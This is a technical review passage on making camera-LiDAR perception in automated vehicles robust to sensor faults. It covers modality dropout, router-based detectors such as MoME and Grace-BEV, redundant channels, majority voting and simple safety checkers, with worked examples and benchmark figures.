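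At ten frames a second, waiting for five high frames takes 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m. If frames were independent and 0.1 per cent of them gave false readings, five false readings in a row would occur about once in three million years.

As with the dependence monitor in the previous section, correlation between successive frames removes most of this benefit. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives the false-alarm rate of this kind of test by assuming that successive samples are independent, but a false reflection from a wet road, for example, will probably last for several frames. In the table, the overall share of high frames stays at 0.1 per cent, while the probability that one high frame follows another varies.

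| Chance that a high frame follows a high frame | Separate episodes per hour | Episodes of at least five frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 36 | almost none |
| 50% | 18 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Waiting still helps, but it leaves one to three false alarms an hour instead of almost none. Finding the right figure for a particular car requires long recordings of ordinary driving, because separate test frames do not show how long false readings last.

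Waiting for five high readings in a row can also delay detecting a real fault by more than 0.5 seconds. With the threshold at 10.83, a 2 m bias in sensor A produces a high reading 74 per cent of the time. If the random errors are independent, getting five in a row takes 1.4 seconds on average, which is about 41 m of travel at 30 m/s.

Averaging the disagreement over five frames works better in the same 0.5 seconds. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest bias that reaches the threshold falls from 1.7 m to 0.75 m. Correlated errors reduce this gain too, and if the error is the same in all five frames, their average contains no more information than one frame.

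When faults are rare, even a few false alarms are a problem. If a sensor fails silently once in 1,000 hours and the monitor raises one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A driver would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and a car that braked hard at each one could cause accidents.

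## Training methods and network designs that preserve a fallback

Detecting a failed sensor helps only if the system can still work with the others, and most standard camera-LiDAR detectors find no objects without LiDAR. To have a fallback, the network must learn to use each sensor alone and to rely on the working one when the other fails. Some methods change only the training, while others add separate paths through the network and a component that chooses between them.

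### Modality dropout

Modality dropout removes one sensor's input at random during training. In the version that Zhang, Wang and Zuo used for their detector Grace-BEV, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training sample. With probability 0.25, replace its LiDAR scan with an empty one. With probability 0.25, replace its camera images with zeros. Otherwise leave both unchanged.
2. Run the network and compare its output with the full set of labelled objects, including those that the remaining sensor can hardly detect.
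3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the error, as in ordinary training.

Dropout speeds up learning from the weaker input because the network cannot always use the stronger one to fit the target first. In the linear example from the theory section, where y = x_A + 3x_B and the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, B's branch grew at a rate of 0.57 once the network had learned A. The rate is 4.8 in samples without A, so dropping A from a quarter of the samples raises the average rate to 1.63, nearly three times as fast.

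Dropout also changes the final weights. The table shows the best weights for this example if training sometimes replaces A, but never B, with its average value. The last column shows how far the output moves if A silently reads 2 units too high.

| Training | Weight of A | Weight of B | Unexplained variance, both present | Unexplained variance, A missing | Shift caused by A's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
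| Nothing removed | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| A removed from 25% of samples | 0.48 | 4.15 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| A removed from 50% of samples | 0.32 | 4.51 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Separate weights for each case | 1.00 or 0 | 3.00 or 4.80 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.00 |

A network with one set of weights has to trade accuracy with A against accuracy without it. Removing A from a quarter of the samples cuts the unexplained variance without A from 4.00 to 1.19, but reduces accuracy somewhat when both inputs work. The network in the last row avoids this trade-off by switching to a second set of weights when A is missing, which is roughly what gates and routers are for. But when a reading is biased rather than missing, that network keeps its normal weights, so the bias does as much harm as it would without dropout.

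Results with real detectors vary widely. CMT, whose training included missing sensors, scored 70.3 mAP with both sensors and 38.3 without LiDAR in tests by Park and colleagues. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo added dropout to BEVFusion-MIT, it helped only with complete loss of the LiDAR, where the score rose from 0.0 to just 12.1. The normal score fell from 66.9 to 56.1, the score without cameras from 56.2 to 44.1, and the score with only four LiDAR beams from 41.2 to 18.1.

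The designs of the two detectors probably explain much of this difference. CMT attends directly to camera and LiDAR features, each marked with its position, so it can work from the image features alone. BEVFusion-MIT merges the two sensors' overhead grids in the same layers whether or not a sensor is missing, much like the network with one set of weights. The training schedule may also have mattered, because Grace-BEV, which is built on BEVFusion-MIT, used the same dropout on a more careful schedule and lost no normal accuracy.

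The proportion of training samples missing each sensor also matters, because training against dependence on LiDAR can create a dependence on cameras. Zhang, Wang and Zuo left half of Grace-BEV's training samples complete and varied how often each sensor was missing from the other half. With LiDAR missing from 10 per cent of all training samples, the detector scored 22.1 without it, between the 5.2 and 32.8 reported earlier for 0 and 25 per cent. When LiDAR was missing from 50 per cent, every sample had camera data. The detector still scored 32.0 without LiDAR, but its score without cameras dropped to 34.8. Ordinary BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2 without cameras, although its training never removed them either.

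### MoME: three decoders and a router

MoME, the detector by Park and colleagues, starts from a fixed set of object queries, each representing a possible object at some position. A decoder refines a query by attending to sensor features, then predicts the object's class and box. MoME has one decoder for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both, and a router sends each query to only one decoder.

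The router calculates a probability for each decoder from the features near the query's position, within a window of 5 × 5 cells on the LiDAR grid and 15 × 15 on the camera's feature map. It sends the query to the decoder with the highest probability. A detector can therefore use the camera decoder for a car that the LiDAR cannot detect and the combined decoder for another car in the same frame.

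Training has two stages. For the first 20 epochs, every query passes through all three decoders, and each decoder is trained to reduce its own detection error. No sensor is missing at this stage, but the camera decoder still has to learn to find objects without LiDAR. The researchers then freeze the decoders and train the router for two epochs, with LiDAR missing from a third of the samples and cameras from another third. The router is trained to choose the camera decoder when LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras are missing, and the combined decoder when both are present.

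| Test | CMT | MoME | Queries to camera decoder | Queries to combined decoder | Queries to LiDAR decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3 | 71.2 | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| LiDAR lost | 38.3 | 42.5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Cameras lost | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| LiDAR sees only 120° ahead | 43.9 | 50.6 | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Object points missing | 66.7 | 67.0 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Mud on the cameras | 65.0 | 65.6 | 4% | 81% | 15% |
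| Fog | 66.3 | 67.9 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Snow | 62.6 | 63.5 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

MoME's largest gain over CMT comes when the LiDAR covers only a third of the full 360 degrees. In that case, the router sends 38 per cent of queries to the combined decoder, close to the share of the surroundings that the LiDAR still covers. With four LiDAR beams, missing object points or mud on the cameras, MoME beats CMT by less than 1 point. CMT, with its dropout and simpler design, already provides most of MoME's robustness to these faults.

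The benefit of the three decoders depends heavily on the router. When Park and colleagues ran all three and kept the most confident result for each query, the clean score fell to 33.4, because the decoders' confidences were not comparable. Replacing the router's local attention with ordinary attention, which is not restricted to nearby features, lowered the score in the 120-degree test from 50.6 to 25.7. The router adds little running time, since MoME takes 274 milliseconds per frame and the single-decoder version takes 270.

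### Grace-BEV: a camera path that needs no LiDAR

Grace-BEV keeps BEVFusion-MIT's overhead grid but builds the image part from the two paths described earlier, one guided by LiDAR and one independent of it. The router calculates the average and maximum of each LiDAR feature over the whole grid, and a small network turns these numbers into the mixing coefficient α.

A second component combines this image grid with the LiDAR features. It multiplies each feature in each grid cell by a gate, a calculated number between 0 and 1, so the network can suppress some features in one area and keep them in another. The gates start near 0.5, which favours neither sensor at the beginning of training.

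Zhang, Wang and Zuo train the detector in three phases:

1. The independent image path starts from a trained camera-only detector and trains for one more epoch without LiDAR.
2. The router and gates train for three epochs with modality dropout, while the image and LiDAR encoders stay fixed.
3. The whole network trains for another three epochs with the same dropout, at a hundredth of the previous learning rate.

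The researchers then left out or changed parts of this schedule.

| Training | Clean | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Encoders not fixed in phase 2 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| No phase 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Phase 1 without a trained camera detector | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Everything trained at once | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| No phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

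Starting phase 1 from scratch lowered performance by only 4 points with both sensors but by 15 points without LiDAR, so a normal test would have shown little of the damage to the fallback. The result also supports SiMO's approach of training each branch separately first.

The score of 4.8 after training everything at once is weaker evidence, because that version's training had gone badly in general. It scored only 41.6 with both sensors working, 25 points below ordinary BEVFusion-MIT. Its fallback was still affected more than its normal performance, since it kept 12 per cent of its clean score without LiDAR, compared with 48 per cent for the fully trained version.

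Zhang, Wang and Zuo also compared the learned router with simple rules that calculate α from the number of LiDAR points, their density, or the share of directions they cover. Over five kinds of sensor failure, the rules averaged about 45 mAP and the learned router 48.9. The rules were at a disadvantage because the rest of the network had trained with the learned router. An engineer can inspect a rule based on point density and work out when it would fail, so a gap of 4 points may be acceptable in a safety-critical system.

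The researchers saw similar gains when they added the design to two other detectors, which scored 34.2 and 34.7 without LiDAR. On BEVFusion-MIT, the design added only 0.05 milliseconds per frame. It also raised the score with a 120-degree LiDAR view from 20.2 to 41.1, though MoME scored 48.6 in the same comparison. MoME may have scored higher because it chooses separately for each object, whereas Grace-BEV uses a single α for the whole scene.

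### Shared layers and scene descriptions

*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler change to BEVFusion. It averages the camera and LiDAR grids when both are available and passes on the remaining grid when one is missing. The same later layers process the result in all three cases. Every training sample appears three times, once with both sensors and once with each sensor alone.

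This worked well when the cameras were lost but not when LiDAR was lost. The detector scored 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 with LiDAR alone and 20.0 with cameras alone. In the same comparison, the unmodified BEVFusion scored 56.4 with LiDAR alone and 1.1 with cameras alone. UniBEV, an older design for missing sensors, scored 35 with cameras alone. One likely reason for the low camera score is that Essl and colleagues kept the encoders fixed, so training could not improve the image features. Grace-BEV improves these features in its first phase.

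SB-BEVFusion also needs a signal that a sensor is missing before it can stop averaging. If the LiDAR freezes without a fault signal, the old scan still makes up half of the average. In tests with damaged data, the averaging version kept a mean of 76.8 per cent of its normal score, compared with 74.9 for BEVFusion and 76.6 for UniBEV. These percentages are based on the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed, so they are not comparable with the mAP results above.

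Like MoME, SARFusion has three branches and a router for each object. Zhao, Zheng and Li add a summary of the whole scene, which they train to match written descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. The router uses this summary together with the features near each object. The network calculates the summary from its sensor data, so it doesn't need a written description when the car is driving.

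The scene summary added little. A version with one combined branch scored 70.7, three branches with a router scored 70.8, and adding the scene summary raised this to 71.1. The order of training mattered more. Training the branches first, then the scene summary and then the router gave 71.1; training everything together gave 65.7. With three branches and no router, the score was 52.4.

SARFusion's reported advantage in bad weather is hard to judge. It scored 69.2 in fog, 7.8 points above the 61.4 that Zhao, Zheng and Li report for CMT. But Park and colleagues report a higher fog score for CMT, 66.3, and 67.9 for MoME, a model that the SARFusion comparison leaves out. SARFusion's lead over MoME would be only 1.3 points. The published scores cover weather and light but not a completely missing sensor, so they don't show how well SARFusion's fallback works.

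### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues leave a trained detector unchanged and add small modules that correct the features from each sensor before the detector combines them. Each module calculates a correction and multiplies it by a scale that starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. Training on artificially damaged data then adjusts the modules to improve detections rather than to make the features look cleaner. This suits a detector already in use because the manufacturer does not have to retrain it.

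Modules for both sensors raised one detector's average score on KITTI-C from 73.7 to 77.0 without lowering its score on clean data. Most of the gain was in bad weather, where the score rose from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. The score for damage caused by moving objects hardly improved, from 28.2 to 29.2. The training data contained many kinds of image damage, some of which probably resembled the damage in the tests, so the gains for an unfamiliar fault could be smaller.

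Adding the modules to MoME helped much less. The average score over 21 kinds of moderate damage rose from 62.2 to 63.2, and 11 of the 21 improved, but the score on clean data fell by 0.5 points. With LiDAR missing altogether, the score fell from 42.4 to 42.1. This is unsurprising, because a correction cannot restore information the sensor never delivered.

Repair also did little against simulated crosstalk, the fault that harmed MoME most. The modules raised its score only from 10.8 to 16.3.

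### Balancing the speed of learning

Another group of methods acts on the unequal learning speeds that contribute to over-reliance. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, slow down the input that is ahead. Each encoder in their networks makes its own prediction, alongside the fused one, and has its own error to reduce. After every epoch, the method calculates a version of the conditional utilization rate for each input:

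u_A = (fused accuracy − accuracy of B's prediction) / fused accuracy.

If the two rates differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.2, MILES reduces the learning rate of the encoder with the higher rate for the next epoch, for example by half. One ordinary joint network recognised emotions with an accuracy of 62.6 per cent, while its audio encoder alone scored 58.2 per cent and its video encoder alone scored 26.6 per cent. The rates would be 0.58 for audio and 0.07 for video, so MILES would reduce the audio encoder's learning rate.

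Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout also trained a separate network on each input, and these networks provide the single-input reference. The table shows the weaker input in each of their four tasks.

| Task | Weaker input | Ordinary joint training | MILES | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion from speech and video | Video | 26.6 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| Objects from images and spoken names | Images | 29.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
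| Digits from images and speech | Speech | 53.9 | 84.9 | 88.9 |
| Film genre from plot and poster | Poster | 27.9 | 36.6 | 38.9 |

MILES nearly closed the gap to the reference in every task, but changing the learning rates accounted for only part of this. In the object task, the image encoder already reached about 58 per cent with equal learning rates, probably because it was trained to reduce its own error. MoME trains its camera decoder the same way.

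Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, speed up training for the weaker input instead. They attach a simple classifier, called a probe, to each encoder. The probe learns from the encoder's features but does not change them, so its accuracy measures how much useful information the features contain, regardless of how much the fused output uses them. The method multiplies the weaker encoder's gradient by up to 1.5 or 1.75.

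On the emotion dataset, accuracy was 61.6 per cent with ordinary training and 62.7 per cent with the boost alone. An older method that slows down the stronger input gave 69.1 per cent, and the two methods together gave 71.5 per cent. On another dataset, with encoders trained from scratch, the combination lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. With two inputs, the formula gives the weaker one almost the full boost whether its probe trails by 27 points or by 2. It would also amplify an input that contained only noise.

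Fernando and colleagues use multi-objective training, which treats the fused error and each input's own error as separate goals and tries to reduce each without increasing another. Vo and colleagues tested one such method, MMPareto, which raised accuracy on the emotion dataset from 61.6 to 65.5 per cent but changed it by less than 1 point on six other datasets.

These results depend on the set-up. Vo and colleagues ran MILES on the emotion dataset with a different optimiser and three video frames instead of one, without retuning it. The network learned poorer features from the weaker input than it did with ordinary training. In the original tests of MILES, the network had performed as well on that input as one trained on it alone.

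Balance in classification may do little to protect a vehicle that loses a sensor. The MILES results measure each encoder's own prediction, not the fused output after an input has disappeared. A vehicle could switch to the remaining encoder's prediction, but only if something had identified the faulty sensor. In the linear example, the network reaches the same final weights however quickly it learns each input, so balancing does not improve its performance without A. Dropout changes those weights because it changes the training data. Rebalancing may therefore be most useful for producing better encoders, which can then be used with dropout or a router.

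### How much performance remains

The table compares results without LiDAR and without cameras. The figures for UniBEV, CMT and MoME come from Park and colleagues, those for SB-BEVFusion from Essl and colleagues, and those for the other two from Zhang, Wang and Zuo. Small differences mean little because the figures come from different sources.

| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost | Share kept without LiDAR |
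|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 0% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 | 30% |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 48% |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 55% |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 54% |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 60% |

The best designs preserve a fallback, but it is far weaker than the complete system. Over-reliance seems to cause little of the remaining loss. Two camera-only detectors in Zhao, Zheng and Li's comparison score 34.3 and 37.0 on the same dataset, and Grace-BEV without LiDAR matches the camera-only detector from its own first phase. Better fusion can therefore add little to that score. A higher score would require a better camera detector or another sensor that measures distance.

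Some of the points lost in a score of 33 to 43 come from objects that the detector found but put in the wrong place, because cameras often misjudge distance. The score therefore does not mean that the car misses most objects. The nuScenes test counts a detection as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true position, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A pedestrian detected 3 m too far away counts only under the 4 m limit. Such errors are still dangerous, because the car needs to know how far away an object is to brake in time.

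### Missing data and wrong data

MoME's router learned from samples in which each sensor was either working or completely absent. Training treated the combined decoder as the correct choice whenever both sensors delivered data, so the router was never trained to avoid a sensor whose data were present but wrong. In fog, it still sent 99 per cent of queries to the combined decoder. That was reasonable in this case, since MoME scored 67.9, but it shows that the router barely responds to a kind of damage missing from its training.

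The crosstalk result may reflect the same weakness. False points fill the LiDAR grid, so the scan does not resemble the empty one that the router learned to avoid. However, Thai and colleagues do not explain the collapse, and the problem could also be in the decoders.

Grace-BEV did better than BEVFusion-MIT in every simulated weather test, although missing sensors were the only failures included in its training. In the second-heaviest snow, it scored 12.1, about the same as the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, so the useless images were no longer reducing its accuracy. In the heaviest snow, it scored 2.5. The simulated snow both damages the images and adds false LiDAR points, which leaves no reliable sensor to fall back on.

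Park and colleagues did not include frozen sensors in their failure tests. Zhang, Wang and Zuo delayed one sensor by up to three frames, and Grace-BEV kept its lead over BEVFusion-MIT. A frozen sensor, however, falls further behind with every frame, and a router that receives only the latest scan cannot distinguish a repeated scan from a normal one. Similarly, wrong speeds misled the fusion module of the driving planner AdaptiveAD, even though a separate branch planned from the scene.

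One remedy is to connect a separate fault monitor to a detector trained with dropout. When the monitor detects a LiDAR fault, it blanks the scan, replacing wrong data with missing data, which the detector has learned to handle. Blanking a LiDAR with crosstalk would raise MoME's mAP from 10.8 to 42.4, while blanking a healthy one would lower it from 71.2 to 42.4. Judged by mAP alone, blanking would therefore help on average if the chance of crosstalk were above about 48%. Milder LiDAR noise usually lowered MoME's mAP by less than 2 points, far less than blanking would, so the monitor would have to estimate how severe a fault is as well as detect it.

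## Independent channels, voting and fallback control

A detector with a trained fallback still relies on its own network to decide when to use the fallback. In other designs, a second perception system, a vote or a simple rule outside the network can overrule it, which limits the harm when the network is wrong. These designs can work even if training has left the fusion too dependent on one sensor, provided whatever overrules the network doesn't depend on that sensor.

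An invented example shows how they differ. A car drives at 15 m/s towards a stopped lorry 40 m ahead, and its planner aims to stop 5 m short. The camera measures 39 m and the radar 41 m, but the LiDAR has a silent fault and reads 60 m, which is 20 m too far. A fusion network that weights the LiDAR at 0.96 and the other two sensors at 0.02 each estimates the distance as 59.2 m. The car therefore brakes too gently, at 2.1 m/s², and hits the lorry at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

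### What counts as a channel

A perception channel is a complete path from a sensor to a result the car can act on, such as a distance or a list of obstacles. The network in the example has three inputs but is only one channel, because it delivers one distance. No later component can recover the 39 m and 41 m readings from it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same objection to the usual practice of merging camera, radar and LiDAR data into one model of the surroundings. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the subsystems are not independent, so mud on the front camera can affect a car that might have driven safely on radar and LiDAR alone.

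Expert branches inside one network don't solve this, since they usually share a processor, training data and a router. Even separate networks can make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that engineers cannot assume their errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. Its findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras and LiDAR.

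Physically different sensors can still share clocks, calibration procedures, processors, power supplies, training data and sensitivity to the same surroundings, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots. If a vehicle is moving at 15 m/s and its camera and LiDAR take their timestamps from a clock that is 0.1 seconds wrong, both misplace a stationary object by 1.5 m and still agree with each other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that changing the fusion weights cannot correct position errors from a calibration fault.

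### How common causes limit redundancy

The figures in the next table are illustrative. They assume that the dominant sensor develops a silent fault once in a million hours, and that the car then does something dangerous unless a second channel contradicts the sensor. The last column also assumes a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year.

| Design | Dangerous faults per hour | Per year in the fleet |
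|---|---|---|
| The output follows one sensor | 1 in a million | 300 |
| Independent second channel, both fail within the same hour | 1 in a trillion | 0.0003 |
| Second channel, 2% of faults affect both | 2 in a hundred million | 6 |
| Second channel, 0.1% of faults affect both | 1 in a billion | 0.3 |
| Independent backup, checked every 1,000 hours | 5 in ten billion | 0.15 |
| Independent backup that fails 100 times as often, checked every 1,000 hours | 5 in a hundred million | 15 |

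If only 2 per cent of faults have a shared cause, the rate of double faults is 20,000 times higher than if the sensors were fully independent. Making both sensors ten times as reliable would reduce the rate of coincidental double faults a hundredfold, but the rate of common-cause double faults only tenfold.

The figure of one in a trillion also assumes that the car detects each fault within an hour. If the backup is checked only every 1,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. At a fault rate of one in a million hours, there is then a 1 in 2,000 chance that the backup has already failed when the main sensor does. At a rate of one in 10,000 hours, the chance is about 5 per cent.

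Channels can fail together even without a shared fault. Suppose each channel fails once in a million hours on average, but only in fog, which occurs in 1 per cent of hours. Each then fails once in 10,000 hours of fog. Even if the failures are independent within the fog, both channels fail together 100 times as often as they would if failures were independent across all hours. Kuhn found that frames hard for one sensor tend to be hard for the other, which is a reason to expect such joint failures.

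*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses redundancy to make testing practical. Checking the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. The paper proposes three subsystems, each based on a different technology and engineered separately, that decide by majority vote. If each errs with a probability of at most p, the majority errs with a probability of at most 3cp², where c measures dependence and equals 1 when errors are independent. In that case, limiting the majority to one error in a billion hours requires each subsystem to err at most once in about 55,000 hours, which a test fleet can check.

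But the 2 per cent of common causes in the table corresponds to a c of 20,000. You can't find c by testing each subsystem separately, and measuring it directly requires observing joint failures, which are nearly as rare as the errors the argument was meant to avoid measuring. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the case for independence, which has to come largely from the design.

### Middle values and majority votes

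Middle-value selection uses the middle reading from three channels. With readings of 39, 41 and 60 m, the car uses 41 m and stops 4 m short of the lorry. The result would be the same if the LiDAR read 600 m instead of 60 m.

Using the middle value of three sensors loses some accuracy in normal operation. Suppose a third sensor as precise as B joins range sensors A and B from the first section. The best weighted average has a typical error of about 0.1 m, and almost all of its accuracy comes from A. The middle value has a typical error of a little over 0.2 m, because it often comes from one of the less precise sensors. A model trained only for accuracy on healthy data would therefore not learn to use the middle value.

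The decision to brake is a yes or no, so the car can't take a middle value as it would with numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a two-out-of-three vote for such decisions. Each sensor channel separately checks whether the car is violating a safety constraint, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if at least two channels report a violation. In the lorry example, the camera and radar outvote the LiDAR and the car brakes. If the LiDAR alone detected a lorry that wasn't there, its single vote would not stop the car.

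Suppose that each channel misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles and reports an obstacle on 1 in 1,000 stretches of empty road, and that errors are independent between channels.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if either of two channels reports an obstacle | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| Brake only if both of two channels do | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
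| Brake if at least two of three channels do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

With two channels, engineers have to choose between reducing missed detections and reducing false alarms. A third channel reduces both, but only while no more than one channel is wrong. On the XL Airways Airbus, two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one. The channels' outputs must also refer to the same object, so the car has to match a radar echo with the right box in the camera image before voting.

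*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* holds every channel in its redundant design to the same integrity requirement it would have to meet alone, because what each channel perceives is uncertain. It does so even though the vote protects against hardware and software errors in any one channel.

Separate channels also need more hardware. In one design in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022), the camera, radar and LiDAR each have their own microcontroller and power supply, and a fourth microcontroller handles the vote. All four share one control unit, so damage to that unit could disable the whole vote. Another design uses two separate control units, each with two microcontrollers that compare their results. This comparison can catch a faulty microcontroller, but not wrong LiDAR data that both receive. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent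 for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that running channels in parallel typically also adds computing and synchronisation overhead. If the channels synchronise to a single clock, that clock becomes another common cause of failure.

### A simple checker over a complex system

A checker needs less hardware than a full second channel because it does only one job. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for Apollo. It uses geometry rather than a trained network to separate LiDAR points on the road from points on obstacles, then groups the obstacle points. It doesn't classify the obstacles, since a car can avoid an object without classifying it. If the checker finds an obstacle that Apollo's detector has missed, and the car might not be able to stop before hitting it, the checker applies the brakes.

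Because the algorithm is simple, Bansal and colleagues could work out how far away it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. The highest speed at which the car can still stop in time is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the available stopping distance. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m. The guarantee is so much shorter because a low obstacle far away reflects too few beams. The measured computing times add up to 0.048 seconds in the worst case, not 0.01, but this would lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

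They tested the checker in two ways:

- **Recorded drives.** In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. Manual inspection attributed 153 of these to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into pieces, which left no missed obstacles.
- **Simulation.** The researchers deleted a vehicle from the list of objects Apollo had detected, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. Below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. Above it, the checker sometimes braked too late.

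The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it depends on the LiDAR working. In the lorry example, the checker would fail because it would also place the lorry 20 m too far away. At 15 m/s, it brakes when an obstacle appears to be about 15 m away, but the lorry would still appear to be 20 m away at impact. If the network depended on its camera instead and glare hid the lorry, the same checker would find the lorry in the LiDAR data and stop the car. A checker for a LiDAR-dominated detector should therefore use radar or cameras, although it may then be harder to prove what it can detect. Bansal and colleagues leave using several sensors to future work.

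Yang and Wang's monitor checks a detector's output against written rules. The main rule requires the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In simulation, the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in difficult scenes and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule could also miss a frozen camera, because the detector would report a pedestrian in the frozen image with the same confidence in every frame. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) combines checks on the sensors themselves with plausibility checks, partly because a second learned perception system would need much more computing power and have the same weaknesses as the first.

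### Limiting what one sensor can change

A car can also limit how much one sensor can change a command. Suppose it calculates its braking from the camera and radar, and the full fusion network may reduce that braking by at most 0.5 m/s². In the lorry example, the camera and radar give 3.2 m/s² and the network gives 2.1 m/s², so the car brakes at 2.7 m/s². The braking calculated from the camera and radar increases as the lorry gets closer, so the car still stops about 5 m short. It brakes harder towards the end, at about 4.5 m/s² with a metre to go.

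This design assumes that the camera and radar can produce a usable command without the LiDAR. It also needs different limits on how much the LiDAR can add to or reduce braking. If only the LiDAR detects a pedestrian, an extra 0.5 m/s² of braking is almost useless. Allowing the LiDAR to add unlimited braking solves this, but then any false LiDAR object can stop the car. The limits must also apply to the total change over time, because small changes can add up to a large one, as MCAS's repeated commands did on the 737 MAX.

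### Architectures tested on vehicles

*Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) describes an early example, a driverless race car that finds the coloured landmarks beside the track independently with LiDAR and with cameras. The course is simple enough for the car to follow with either sensor. A separate module detects faulty sensors and excludes them when the car estimates its speed. The paper reports that the car can race safely with any single sensor out of action.

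*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary driving. One network detects objects from camera images and another from LiDAR points. A function monitor compares the two networks' results for each object's class, distance and size within a safe zone around the car, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor ignores everything outside the zone to avoid alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect.

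If the networks disagree, a voter is supposed to exclude the one that deviates from the majority. This requires at least three networks, but the test car had only two. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes an earlier version that required two different sensor sources to detect objects in the zone consistently. In the lorry example, the two-network version would stop the car once either network placed the lorry inside the zone, because it couldn't determine which network was wrong.

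The full design also has a fallback that groups LiDAR points and classifies them by fixed rules about shape and size. An anomaly monitor switches to this fallback when the scene looks unlike the training data. In the tests, the monitor used only the camera. An unfamiliar image could therefore make the car rely on the LiDAR even when the LiDAR was faulty.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network detected a truck, the LiDAR network detected no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. In the other, a person lay on the ground in an unfamiliar posture, and the anomaly monitor stopped the car. After retraining on that recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Two staged scenes can't establish detection or false-stop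 rates, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the rule-based fallback.

Zhou and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a more gradual switch for cameras and radar called gated failover. The system has three prediction paths: one that uses only the camera, one that relies mainly on radar, and one that uses both. A module weights the paths by each sensor's estimated uncertainty and by how well the two sensors agree. The module would learn the weights from the errors each path makes on clean, damaged and missing data.

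To find out which sensor is wrong when the two disagree, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier fused scenes and the car's own motion. They would then suspect the sensor whose reading differs more from the prediction. This has the same weakness as the Kalman filter test described earlier, because the radar will look faulty if a drifting camera dominated the earlier scenes. The method would be safer if the prediction came from a source the camera cannot dominate.

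### Slowing down and stopping

Once a car has detected a fault, it can continue at a speed that suits its remaining sensors. Bansal and colleagues' formula gives such a speed, but the car needs time to slow down to it. Slowing from 30 m/s to 17.7 m/s at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 4.1 seconds and 98 m. Over that distance, the car is moving too fast for the fallback to guarantee that it can stop in time.

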